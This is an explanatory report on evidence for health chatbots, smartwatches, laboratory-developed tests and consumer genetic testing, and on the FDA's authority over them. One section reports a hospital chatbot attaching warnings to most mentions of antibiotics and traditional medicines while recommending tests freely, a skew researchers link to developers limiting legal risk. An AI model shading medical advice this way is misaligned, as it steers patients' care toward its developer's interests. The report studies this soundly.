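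Google's experimental Wayfinding AI asks questions to get more context before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of 130 people, participants found it more helpful than the model it was based on and preferred its questions and the way it tailored its answers. The study did not test whether they made better decisions.

Another approach is to teach the user. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called P&P Care with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Half of them first received lessons on using it, including videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start a conversation. Evaluators who did not know who had taken the lessons then scored the conversations for how well participants understood their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People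 aged 40 or over gained about twice as much as younger people, and rural participants gained less than urban ones.

This result favours the lessons, but both groups used the chatbot, so the trial could not show whether P&P Care is better than no chatbot. The trial's main outcome was the quality of a conversation. Li and colleagues had considered a comparison with usual care, but there were too few primary care doctors, and some were reluctant to have their routine practice recorded.

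### A chatbot before a hospital appointment

Chen and colleagues studied real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June and early July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, a computer randomly assigned them to receive a link to a free chatbot or no link. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and gave general medical information, usually about a day before the visit. The main comparison covered 11,666 completed visits.

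Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had the link. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers still compared all visits with a link against all visits without one, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. The people who chose to use the chatbot were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so comparing them with everyone else would have mixed the chatbot's effect with those differences. The drawback is that the result includes many people who never opened the chatbot.

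| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | 4.6 points lower |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | 2.7 points higher |
| Prescription for traditional Chinese medicine | | 2.2 points lower |
| Antibiotic prescription | | 1.5 points lower |
| Return to the same hospital within two weeks | | 1.2 points lower, of borderline significance |

For every 1,000 visits with an offer, 46 fewer ended with a prescription and 27 more included a test. Total spending did not change significantly.

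To estimate the effect on people who used the chatbot, the researchers essentially divided these figures by the 17% take-up rate, which gives a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing. This calculation assumes that the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, and the result applies only to people who choose to use such a tool. The effect is surprisingly large given that users sent, on average, little more than one message per visit. Repeating the study at another hospital would make the estimate more convincing.

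Differences among doctors make the result more plausible. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' own medical knowledge, and were largely absent among those who believed patients should strictly follow their recommendations. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell most among doctors who had prescribed it heavily before the experiment. Patients without the chatbot who saw the same doctors received the same care as before.

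In a survey, 83.3% of patients with access to the chatbot were very satisfied with their visits, compared with about 86% of those without access, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of those with access, 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. Both comparisons are uncertain because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access were less likely to answer. Hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests. Doctors who saw patients with access were more likely to report clear descriptions of symptoms, but they also reported lower compliance.

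### How cautious advice can steer care

Care may have changed in this direction because of how the chatbot discussed medicines and tests. In the conversation logs, it attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58% of its replies.

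Chen and colleagues attribute this imbalance to developers limiting their legal risk. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommends a harmful medicine, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary blood test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims.

Caution about antibiotics can also be good medicine, particularly in a country where doctors have often overprescribed them. The researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models to test whether medical evidence alone explained the imbalance. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, which the researchers take as a sign that developers' choices affect the advice. That seems right, although part of the spread comes from counting phrases such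 as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations without caution. The comparison also does not prove that fear of lawsuits caused the pattern, since the models differ in many other ways.

Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this kind of influence. A physician grading one conversation might reasonably accept a warning about side effects and a suggestion to have a blood test. The effect is visible only across thousands of patients, where more get tested and fewer leave with medicine.

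Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better or worse off overall. Fewer prescriptions are good if doctors were overprescribing, but some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed. More tests can find hidden disease but can also waste money. Patients less willing to follow advice may avoid unnecessary treatment or reject useful treatment. The researchers found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes, but they relied on return visits to the same hospital, and a patient may not return because they have recovered, feel less need for follow-up, or have gone elsewhere.

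### Evidence from a smartwatch

Wearables have produced a clearer benefit, though in a more controlled setting. The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands tested the Apple Watch for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. According to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), 437 people aged 65 or over with an elevated risk of stroke received either a watch to wear at least 12 hours a day or standard care.

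Epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026) reports that over six months, doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group (roughly 21 people) and 2.3% of the other group (roughly five). Some of those diagnosed had no symptoms, so they would have had little reason to seek a test. Emergency visits and major cardiovascular events were similar in the two groups, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference in strokes.

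The participants also had more support than most buyers. The researchers chose people at high risk, gave them the watches, and had their heart recordings reviewed remotely within 24 hours. A younger buyer would be less likely to have the condition and might have nobody to check an alert.

The much larger Heartline study set out to measure clinical outcomes as well as diagnoses. It enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned a watch to three-quarters of them, according to *The Heartline experience*. The results were scheduled for presentation in late March 2026, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*. Heartline's app used reminders, health lessons and reward points to encourage people to follow up on alerts, so the study tests the watch and app together.

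### Which outcomes have researchers measured?

The trials measured different things, and most stopped short of health itself:

| Trial | Comparison | Main outcomes measured | Important outcome not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford chatbots | Usual sources of information | Conditions named and care chosen in invented cases | What people do when they are ill |
| Symptom checker and language model | Decisions before using the tool | Correct decisions about care | Whether better decisions improve health |
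| P&P Care | The same chatbot without lessons | Quality of the conversation | Whether the chatbot is better than none |
| Chinese hospital | The same doctors' patients without the chatbot | Prescriptions, tests, spending and return visits | Whether the changes in care were appropriate |
| EQUAL | Standard care | New diagnoses | Whether earlier diagnosis prevents strokes |

Chen and colleagues also describe two favourable trials of chatbots that helped hospital staff. One assisted nurses at an outpatient reception desk, and the other took patients' histories and ordered tests before their specialist appointments. Patient satisfaction improved in both. But the chatbots were part of the hospitals' own services, so these results are weak evidence about a product that someone uses alone at home.

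None of these chatbot trials followed people who asked for advice and then decided whether to seek care. The patients in Sichuan had already booked appointments, and access to the chatbot did not affect whether they attended. The experiment therefore could not detect harm from chatbot advice that leads sick people to stay at home, or benefit from advice that leads reluctant people to seek care.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* is an observational study of 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. The researchers recorded the advice and what users said they intended to do next, but not whether they did it. People may well follow such advice. In an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported acting on its advice about matters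 including health.

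## What did exempting laboratory-developed tests from FDA review lead to?

Laboratories have sold tests of their own design without FDA review for half a century. The exemption let them introduce tens of thousands of tests quickly, and some became standard care. It also let some laboratories sell tests that could not do what was claimed. Nobody knows how many tests fell short, because laboratories generally did not have to list their tests with the FDA or report errors to it. The FDA tried to end the exemption in 2024, but a federal court ruled that the agency had no power over these tests.

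### Half a century without enforcement

A laboratory-developed test is a test that a single laboratory designs and runs. Suppose two companies can detect the same cancer marker in blood. One sells a test kit to hospitals, so it generally has to give the FDA evidence of the kit's accuracy first. The other tests customers' blood in its own laboratory and sells only the results. The FDA has historically exempted the second kind of company from this requirement, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?* (2019).

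Congress created premarket review for medical devices in 1976, but the FDA chose not to enforce it for most in-house tests. Papagiannopoulos writes in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that single hospital laboratories typically developed these tests at the time, and that specialists ran them by hand in small numbers. Large companies later began to market in-house tests nationwide and process samples with automated sequencing machines. Some sold "laboratory-developed" tests that they had not designed and made within one laboratory. The FDA says it never meant to exempt those tests, but it rarely acted against them.

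| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress creates premarket review for devices, and the FDA leaves most in-house tests alone |
| 1988 | Congress passes CLIA, which sets quality standards for laboratories |
| 1992 | The FDA suggests in a draft policy that in-house tests are devices, then drops the draft after laboratories object |
| 1997 | The FDA repeats the claim in a rule on test ingredients, but still does not enforce it |
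| 2014 | The FDA proposes to phase in regulation over nine years |
| 2016–17 | A House committee tells the FDA to stop, and the agency shelves the proposal |
| 2020 | The health department's own lawyers question the FDA's authority |
| May 2024 | The FDA issues a final rule treating in-house tests as devices |
| March 2025 | A federal court vacates the rule |
| September 2025 | The FDA removes the rule's wording from its regulations |

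Members of Congress proposed two competing bills on how to regulate laboratory-developed tests. The VALID Act, first introduced in 2020, would have given the FDA a new way to review tests, separate from its rules for drugs and devices. The VITAL Act would have classed laboratory-developed tests as professional health care and left them under CLIA. Members reintroduced both bills, but neither passed.

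With the 2024 rule, the FDA inserted ten words into its definition of diagnostic products to specify that a laboratory can count as a manufacturer. The agency estimated that this would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and about 10,000 new tests a year. Laboratories would have had to register and report problems in the first two years, and premarket review would have started in the third. But the FDA planned to continue not fully enforcing its requirements for several groups of tests, including the many already on sale that laboratories changed only slightly.

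### What a CLIA inspector checks

Laboratories argue that CLIA already regulates their tests. Under that law, a clinical laboratory needs a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) or accreditation from a body that CMS approves. A laboratory that develops complex tests must have a director who is a physician or holds a doctorate in a relevant science. Inspectors visit regularly, and several times a year an outside organisation conducts proficiency testing by sending the laboratory samples with known contents and checking its answers.

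These requirements cover analytical validity. They do not include a review of clinical validity before sale.

Researchers once linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome, and laboratories began testing patients for it. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) states that every laboratory running the test appears to have detected the virus correctly. But the link was false, and contamination had misled the researchers who reported it. A patient could therefore get an accurate result from a laboratory that had passed every inspection and still learn nothing about the illness.

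New York goes further than CLIA by reviewing some tests, including their clinical validity, before sale. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks most other states could not afford to do the same.

Inspectors can also be slow to find the faults that CLIA does cover. Theranos began selling finger-prick blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Federal inspectors examined its California laboratory about two years later, in the autumn of 2015, after a former employee complained. In January 2016, CMS told the company that conditions there posed immediate jeopardy to patients' health, and that July it moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate. By then Theranos had voided two years of results from its own machines.

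### The FDA's twenty cases

In November 2015, the FDA published 20 case studies of laboratory-developed tests that it believed had harmed or may have harmed patients. Sachs (2015) noted in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory-Developed Tests* that the report appeared just before a House hearing, and that members had questioned FDA officials about the evidence of harm at the previous hearing. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society that later sued the FDA over its rule, responded to every case within a month.

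| Test | The FDA's objection | AMP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OvaSure, screening for ovarian cancer | No proof that it detected cancer, and an inflated positive predictive value | Agreed that the test lacked validity |
| OvaCheck, also for ovarian cancer | No proof that it detected cancer | No laboratory ever offered it in the United States |
| A whooping cough test | False positives led doctors to declare an outbreak that did not exist | The test was sound, but doctors misread the results |
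| A vitamin D test | Faulty calibration gave wrong results | Staff had not followed procedures, which is a matter for CLIA |
| A Duke University test for choosing chemotherapy | Errors in the data and no clinical validation | Researchers had falsified data, and no patient received the test in ordinary care |

AMP weakened the FDA's list considerably. Two of these five tests never went on sale, and review before sale would probably not have stopped laboratory staff from ignoring their own procedures. AMP also pointed out that FDA approval doesn't guarantee that a test helps anyone. It argued that the agency's approval of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer led to vast overuse and many unnecessary biopsies.

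But AMP conceded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in "a few" of the 20 cases. It offered no evidence that the fibromyalgia test or a genetic test meant to predict heart disease was valid, and argued only that a modernised CLIA programme with outside experts should assess such tests. That amounts to admitting that CLIA had not done so. The harm was sometimes serious. In a 2017 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that women without symptoms had undergone major surgery before anyone showed that the ovarian cancer screening they relied on did not work.

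AMP also used at least one number carelessly. It compared eight false positives from the FDA's case on Lyme disease with 50,000 or more tests and concluded that only 0.016% of results were false positives. But those eight were only the ones somebody had noticed, and AMP cited no check of the other results. A few lines earlier, it had written that all types of Lyme tests have high false positive rates.

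Neither side could say how common bad tests were. As AMP stressed, the twenty cases were a tiny fraction of the tests on the market, but the FDA had to find them through published research and newspaper stories. Because there was no register of tests and no duty to report errors, the short list of known failures is weak evidence that failures were rare.

### How well laboratories measure

The evidence on analytical validity is better. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays* (2018) compared the two kinds of test using proficiency testing results for BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, three genes that help doctors choose cancer drugs. Both kinds were highly accurate and performed comparably. The study also found that most laboratories using an approved test had modified it, which turns it into a laboratory-developed test. The two legal categories are therefore less distinct in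 practice.

A companion study, *Performance Comparison of Different Analytic Methods*, covered 6,897 laboratory responses to 35 samples. Laboratories that named no commercial kit were right in 1,123 of 1,160 responses, or 96.8%. Of the 26 commercial kits, 23 were more than 95% accurate.

Other comparisons favour commercial or approved tests slightly. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* draws on a validation study of the FDA-approved cobas test for lung cancer patients, which compared it with the laboratory-developed tests used in a clinical trial:

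| | Approved test | Laboratory-developed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Invalid results | 8.9% | 15.6% |

These differences in accuracy mean that the laboratories' tests give about 22 false positives for every 1,000 patients without the mutation, compared with seven for the approved test. A patient with a false positive could receive a drug that is unlikely to work. The laboratories' tests also produced many more invalid results, which can delay treatment or require another biopsy. These figures come from the approved test's own validation study and a single trial, so they may not apply to American laboratories in general.

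*The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing* reports that, for one EGFR mutation, commercial kits and newer sequencing methods did better than in-house tests using older methods. This suggests the technology may matter more than who designed the test.

Researchers have also disagreed about how to evaluate laboratories' tests. In a pilot study launched in 2016, the SPOT/Dx working group gave laboratories tissue images, engineered samples and simulated data files, according to Tapestry Networks' *Implications of performance variation in next-generation sequencing-based laboratory-developed tests for oncology* (2024). The pilot reportedly found limitations in laboratories' own sequencing tests, including results that differed from those of an FDA-approved test. A committee of the College of American Pathologists then reanalysed the data in *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis*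 (2024), because the pilot had not used the methods of ordinary proficiency programmes. The college runs such programmes and accredits laboratories, so it had a stake in the result.

The proficiency results are good evidence that laboratories measure established markers well, but even perfect scores would not settle the dispute over the FDA's 20 cases. Doctors already know that BRAF, EGFR and KRAS mutations matter for treatment, so these comparisons test only whether a laboratory can find them. They don't test whether a new marker indicates ovarian cancer or fibromyalgia, which was the problem in the worst of the FDA's examples.

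### Two cases where review mattered

According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, the FDA did not extend its usual enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests to COVID-19 tests, so laboratories outside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not offer one without authorisation or a special FDA policy allowing it. The agency later let laboratories start testing before it had finished reviewing their requests.

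FDA officials Shuren and Stenzel reported in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020) that 82 of 125 requests from laboratories (66%) had design or validation problems. Earlier access had allowed several tests into use that turned out to perform poorly or lack proper validation. In most cases, the FDA helped the laboratory correct the problem and continue testing.

Outside reviewers found faults that trained professionals had missed or left uncorrected. No federal reviewer would have checked other in-house tests before sale. However, the 66% is not a failure rate for laboratory-developed tests, because a validation problem can mean either an unreliable test or a study that was too small to tell. These laboratories were also working in an emergency, and Shuren and Stenzel found similar problems among commercial manufacturers, so the figure doesn't show that laboratories were worse. Review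 also delayed access, and every week of waiting for permission left people without a test during a fast-moving epidemic.

Prenatal screening raises a different problem, because even the best available test can give mostly false alarms. Laboratories analyse fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for signs of a chromosome disorder in the fetus. AMP cites a false positive rate of 0.08% for this method, compared with 5% to 6% for older Down syndrome blood screening. It also cites a modelling study in which the newer method reduced invasive follow-up procedures by 60%.

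The chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disorder is. Suppose a test catches every case and wrongly flags 0.08% of unaffected pregnancies. If the disorder occurs in one pregnancy in 500, then out of 100,000 women the test flags 200 correctly and about 80 wrongly, so 71% of its positives are right. If the disorder occurs in one in 10,000, the test flags ten correctly and about 80 wrongly, so only 11% are right. A laboratory could advertise the same 0.08% false positive rate for both disorders.

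AMP replied that a disorder's rarity lowers the test's predictive value "regardless of whether the test is FDA approved or not". This is true, but a reviewer could still require the laboratory to state the predictive value for each disorder. AMP relies on doctors to protect patients by explaining the limits of screening and recommending a diagnostic test before a patient makes any decision about ending the pregnancy. The FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests* page lists an April 2022 safety communication warning that these screening tests may give false results.

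### The laboratories' case against review

The exemption's benefits are harder to list than its failures because tests that work rarely make the news. Laboratories developed the tests for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and those tests are now part of standard care. A hospital laboratory can introduce a test when its doctors need one and change it when new research appears. According to MedTech Dive, the industry argued that the 2024 rule would have slowed development and forced laboratories to offer fewer tests.

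Rare diseases make the cost of review a serious objection. If gathering evidence and taking it through review cost $500,000, spreading that over five years would add $1,000 to the cost of each test for a laboratory that runs 100 a year, but ten cents for one that runs a million a year. A laboratory might stop offering the rare test, leaving patients without it. The FDA accepted that its rule could raise prices and leave laboratories with less money for new tests. It estimated the rule's total cost at $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over twenty years.

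The FDA had planned some relief, such as enforcement discretion for tests that a health system makes for its own patients when no other test meets their need. But this policy was non-binding, so laboratories could not be sure it would last.

AMP also argued that laboratory-developed testing relies on professional judgement and is medical practice, which the FDA has no authority to regulate. Pathologists and geneticists train for years, hold board certificates and are legally responsible for the tests they perform. They discuss results with the doctors who ordered the tests, and those doctors also consider the patient's symptoms and other test results. The argument is strong for a specialist who adapts a test for a colleague's patient, but weaker for a company that runs one test on samples from all over the country, because its laboratory specialists may know little about the patient beyond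 what is on the order form.

Gonzalez (2025), in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, described the laboratories' court victory as a win for patients who would have lost access to "countless cutting-edge tests". His law firm represented AMP in the case. Nobody can verify such predictions, because the court vacated the rule before its first deadline.

### Why the court struck down the rule

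Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas decided *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* on 31 March 2025. The central question was whether a laboratory-developed test is a "device". The statute's definition includes machines, implants, testing chemicals and any "similar or related article". Jordan reasoned that the listed items are all physical objects and that "article" also means a material thing. In his reasoning, a laboratory that runs a test provides a professional service and reports a result rather than selling an object.

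The FDA had argued that it was regulating physical things, the chemicals and instruments that together produce a test result. The court agreed that each of these can be a device but denied that using them together creates another one. An X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist's reading of the image is a service. Similarly, a heart operation does not become a device just because the surgeon uses instruments.

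Jordan also relied on the history. If in-house tests had been devices since 1976, he thought, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA, a separate law for laboratories, in 1988, and CLIA would be "largely, if not entirely, pointless". The FDA replied that CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. Ropes & Gray criticises the court for not engaging meaningfully with this reply. It is the FDA's best argument about patients, but a gap in protection does not by itself give an agency the power to fill it.

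The court was also troubled that the FDA's position implied thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for decades. Because violations of device law can be crimes, only the agency's enforcement discretion would have protected them from prosecution.

Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under an older doctrine called *Chevron*, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to find the best reading themselves.

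The ruling applied nationwide, and the government did not appeal. On 19 September, the FDA announced in the Federal Register (2025) that it was deleting the ten words, a change it called "ministerial in nature". CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab-Developed Tests* described this as a return to enforcement discretion. But enforcement discretion means choosing not to use a power, and under the court's reasoning the FDA doesn't have that power.

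The FDA may not have accepted the full consequences of the exemption. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) reported that the agency also issued final guidance that month on enforcing its rules for laboratory-developed and other diagnostic tests during public health emergencies. Ropes & Gray had concluded that if laboratory-developed tests are not devices, the FDA appears to have no authority over them, even in an emergency.

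### Could the ruling protect software?

Papagiannopoulos suggests that companies could use the court's reasoning to challenge FDA authority over diagnostic software and AI. The reasoning is attractive to them because software is not a material thing in the ordinary sense, and a chatbot's user receives only an answer, much as a laboratory's customer receives only a result. The court also cited *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) among the precedents for its reading of "article". In that case, an appeals court held that digital files sent electronically were not "articles" under trade law.

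The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is a serious obstacle to this argument. It states that certain "software functions" are not devices, which would have been unnecessary if no software could be a device. Its exclusion for decision-support software also does not cover software that analyses medical images. Jordan rejected a reading of device law that would have made CLIA pointless, and a court following the same principle should reject one that makes the software exclusions pointless.

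The exclusions depend on what the software is for, not on where it runs. This weakens an argument a company could make, that Congress had in mind software installed on a machine and not advice provided from the company's own servers. The court's examples also all involved a professional, and it defined laboratory-developed tests as the work of "trained professionals within a single clinical laboratory". When an app assesses a photograph of a mole by itself, no professional is providing a service that could fall outside device law. Congress also wrote a separate law for laboratories but has not written one for chatbots.

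The argument is stronger for companies that combine software with professional work. When a laboratory uses its own algorithm to interpret the samples it tests, the algorithm is arguably part of the service, but Ropes & Gray thinks the FDA could probably still regulate the same algorithm if the laboratory sold it to other laboratories. Mail-in testing companies that use AI could therefore benefit most from the ruling. This isn't certain, because the court described tests that a physician requests for a particular patient, while these companies often sell directly to the customer. The FDA had already treated genetic tests sold to consumers more strictly than those ordered by doctors.

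*Loper Bright* affects software makers whether or not they can call their product a service. Much of the FDA's policy on health software rests on its own interpretations of the statute, such as what counts as a "pattern" of readings. A company that challenges one of these interpretations now has to show only that another is better, not that the FDA's is unreasonable.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

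Laboratory tests and consumer AI products have a similar gap in their evidence. A laboratory can accurately measure a marker that has no medical meaning, and a wellness band can report a valid number that its maker hasn't shown to help detect disease.

The history also shows how enforcement discretion can become hard to end. The FDA now applies it to some symptom checkers because it considers the risk low, as it did with hospital tests in 1976. An industry then grew around the exemption for tests, which raised the costs of ending it. Congress considered bills but passed none, and the court later cited this history as further evidence that the FDA lacked authority. The Cures Act gives the agency a stronger legal position on software, but a long delay could still make it harder to begin enforcement.

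The laboratories' argument about cost applies poorly to the most popular AI products, because it depends on tests that few people need. OpenAI says 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so a $10 million study would cost about three cents per person. A small company with an app for a rare condition could make the argument more convincingly.

The absence of a clinician is a bigger difference. AMP's defence of the 20 tests relied heavily on doctors to know that a screening result needs confirmation and to judge it alongside everything else about the patient. Yet AMP also blamed doctors for the false whooping cough outbreak and for using Lyme tests on the wrong patients. If trained doctors make these mistakes, people reading a result alone at home will probably make more of them. Because the laboratories' best defence relies on doctors, it supports stricter rules when a company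 sells advice directly to consumers.

Chatbots and skin apps also have no equivalent of the inspected laboratory. A mail-in testing company needs a laboratory that meets CLIA's standards, although these do not cover whether its software draws sound conclusions from the sample. The maker of a general chatbot needs no certificate to answer health questions, and does not have to appoint a qualified director or take part in proficiency tests several times a year. CMS could act against Theranos because the company needed a certificate to run its laboratory, but it has no such power over a company whose chatbot misreads a blood test.

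## What did regulators make consumer genetic testing companies prove?

The FDA made companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers prove that a test reads DNA correctly, that research links each reported variant to a disease, and that ordinary people can understand the report. It did not ask for proof that taking the test improves anyone's health. The agency worked out these requirements between 2015 and 2018, after companies had spent years selling disease predictions with almost no review.

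### The undercover purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, twice bought consumer genetic tests undercover. Kutz (2006) described the first round to a Senate committee in *Nutrigenetic Testing*. His investigators bought 14 tests, at $89 to $395 each, from four websites that promised diet and lifestyle advice based on the customer's genes. They sent in 12 swabs from a nine-month-old girl and two from a 48-year-old man, and filled in the questionnaires as 14 invented adults. They had also sent samples from a dog and a cat, but the laboratories could not process them and sent them back.

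At three of the sites, nine of the invented customers had the girl's DNA, so advice based on genes should have been the same for all nine. Instead, it varied with their questionnaire answers. The sites told customers who said they smoked to stop, and told those who said they had never smoked to keep avoiding it. The lifestyle advice was sensible, but giving it did not require a DNA test. One site also recommended "personalized" supplements at about $1,200 a year. It offered the same product to all three of its customers, although their DNA came from two different people, and experts found the pills similar to ordinary vitamins costing $35 a year.

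By 2010, newer companies had a better reputation. *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz, 2010) reported that GAO chose four that the media and scientific publications often called credible, and bought ten tests from each at $299 to $999 per test. Five donors each sent every company two samples, one with their real details and one with an invented age, ethnicity or medical history. GAO then compared the predictions for 15 common diseases. For the samples sent with real details, each donor received contradictory predictions for nine to 12 of them.

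| Donor and disease | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 48, prostate cancer | Average | Average | Below average | Above average |
| Man aged 48, hypertension | Average | Below average | Above average | Not tested |
| Woman aged 37, leukaemia | Above average | Below average | Average | Not tested |
| Woman aged 41, restless leg syndrome | Below average | Above average | Not tested | Average |

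The companies probably read the DNA correctly in most cases, but their predictions differed partly because they used different genetic markers. For prostate cancer, Company 1 used five markers and Company 4 used 18. Company 2 told GAO that none of its competitors was "wrong", which could be true in a narrow sense, because predictions from five markers and from 18 can each be correct on average across many people and still differ for one man. But a man who bought the test to learn his own risk had no way to choose between them.

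GAO's most quoted example is weaker evidence. Two companies told a man with a pacemaker for atrial fibrillation that his risk of the condition was below average. Some people with a below-average risk will still have the disease, as GAO's own experts acknowledged. A better test would compare predictions with diagnoses in thousands of people. GAO stressed that it had not done a scientific study and that its findings applied only to the companies it investigated. Its testimony also gives two different versions of one woman's breast cancer results, although the companies' results disagree in both.

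Most of the underlying research covered people of European descent, which limited the results available to other customers. A donor posing as African American received results for just three of the 15 diseases from Company 3, which had asked for the customer's ethnicity before the sale but had not mentioned this limit. Ten of the 15 companies that GAO contacted also used deceptive or questionable marketing practices. One told a donor that an above-average risk of breast cancer put her "in the high risk of pretty much getting" it.

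GAO referred all the companies to the FDA and the FTC. The FDA's device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, told the House hearing on GAO's findings that his agency should have acted sooner, MM+M reported.

### The FDA's letter to 23andMe

23andMe, a Californian company founded in 2006, analyses saliva that customers send by post. Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) called it "the only remaining substantial pillar" of its industry. On 22 November 2013, the FDA ordered the company to stop marketing its Personal Genome Service.

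The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) based the agency's authority on 23andMe's claims about its test. The company's website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions, and called the service a "first step in prevention" that would let users take steps against diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. These intended uses made the test a medical device. Most of the uses had no existing classification, so 23andMe had to either get full premarket approval or request a new classification.

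The agency worried most about reports on cancer risk from BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants and reports on reactions to medicines. A false positive for a BRCA variant could lead a woman to have preventive surgery, and a false negative could hide a real risk. A customer who believed a wrong result about warfarin, which prevents blood clots, might change the dose without asking a doctor and suffer a clot or a serious bleed.

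The FDA said in the letter that it had no assurance 23andMe's results were right, though it did not accuse the company of giving wrong ones. Since July 2009, the agency had held more than 14 meetings and exchanged hundreds of emails with the company. 23andMe applied for clearance of several uses in 2012 but did not supply the additional information the FDA requested. In January 2013, more than five years after it began selling the service, the company was still completing some of the necessary studies and only planning others. The FDA heard nothing from 23andMe after May, and then learned that the company had started television advertising.

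23andMe did not seriously dispute this account. It publicly admitted that it had "not met the FDA's expectations" on timing and communication (23andMe, 2013). That December, it stopped selling health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry reports and giving customers access to their raw genetic data.

| Date | FDA decision on 23andMe |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Orders the company to stop marketing its health service |
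| February 2015 | Authorises a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, covering one variant |
| April 2017 | Authorises risk reports for ten conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease |
| March 2018 | Authorises a report on three BRCA variants |
| October 2018 | Authorises reports on how genes affect responses to medicines |
| August 2023 | Clears an expansion of the BRCA report to 44 variants |

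### A modest first authorisation

The company then made a much smaller claim, that its test could detect a single variant that causes Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease marked by short stature, sun-sensitive skin and early cancers. The variant is found mostly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and its link to the disease was already well established. A carrier has one copy of a faulty gene and is usually healthy, but if both parents are carriers, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease. The result mainly matters to people planning children.

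ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test* lists four studies. Two checked the test's accuracy, one on 123 samples at one pair of laboratories and the other on 105 samples at another pair. A third tested whether 295 people who had never seen the collection tube could provide a usable sample. The fourth tested whether 302 people, recruited to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and education, understood the instructions and results.

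The rules that came with this authorisation, listed in Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (hereinafter known as PGS)*, require at least 99% accuracy both for people who carry a variant and for people who don't. If a variant is rare enough, most positive results can be false even at that accuracy, so companies must also calculate the positive predictive value for each population. If it is below 5%, the report must warn customers that their result is "very likely to be incorrect due to the rarity of this variant". No such rule applies to the advertised accuracy of a skin app that the FDA has never reviewed.

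### How the 2017 review tested accuracy and understanding

The ten risk reports were a bigger step because they covered common and frightening diseases. The FDA used its de novo pathway (RAPS, 2017), which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market.

23andMe reads DNA with a chip that checks more than 500,000 positions in the genome. To measure accuracy, it compared the chip's results, produced by an independent laboratory, with those from Sanger sequencing, a slower and very reliable method of reading a short stretch of DNA. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*, the two methods agreed on all 203 samples for Factor V Leiden, a variant that promotes blood clots.

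The Alzheimer's report concerns the ε4 form of the APOE gene, and having two copies raises the risk more than having one.

| Copies of ε4, by sequencing | Samples with a result | Chip agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 316 (100%) | 4 |
| One | 127 | 126 (99.2%) | 2 |
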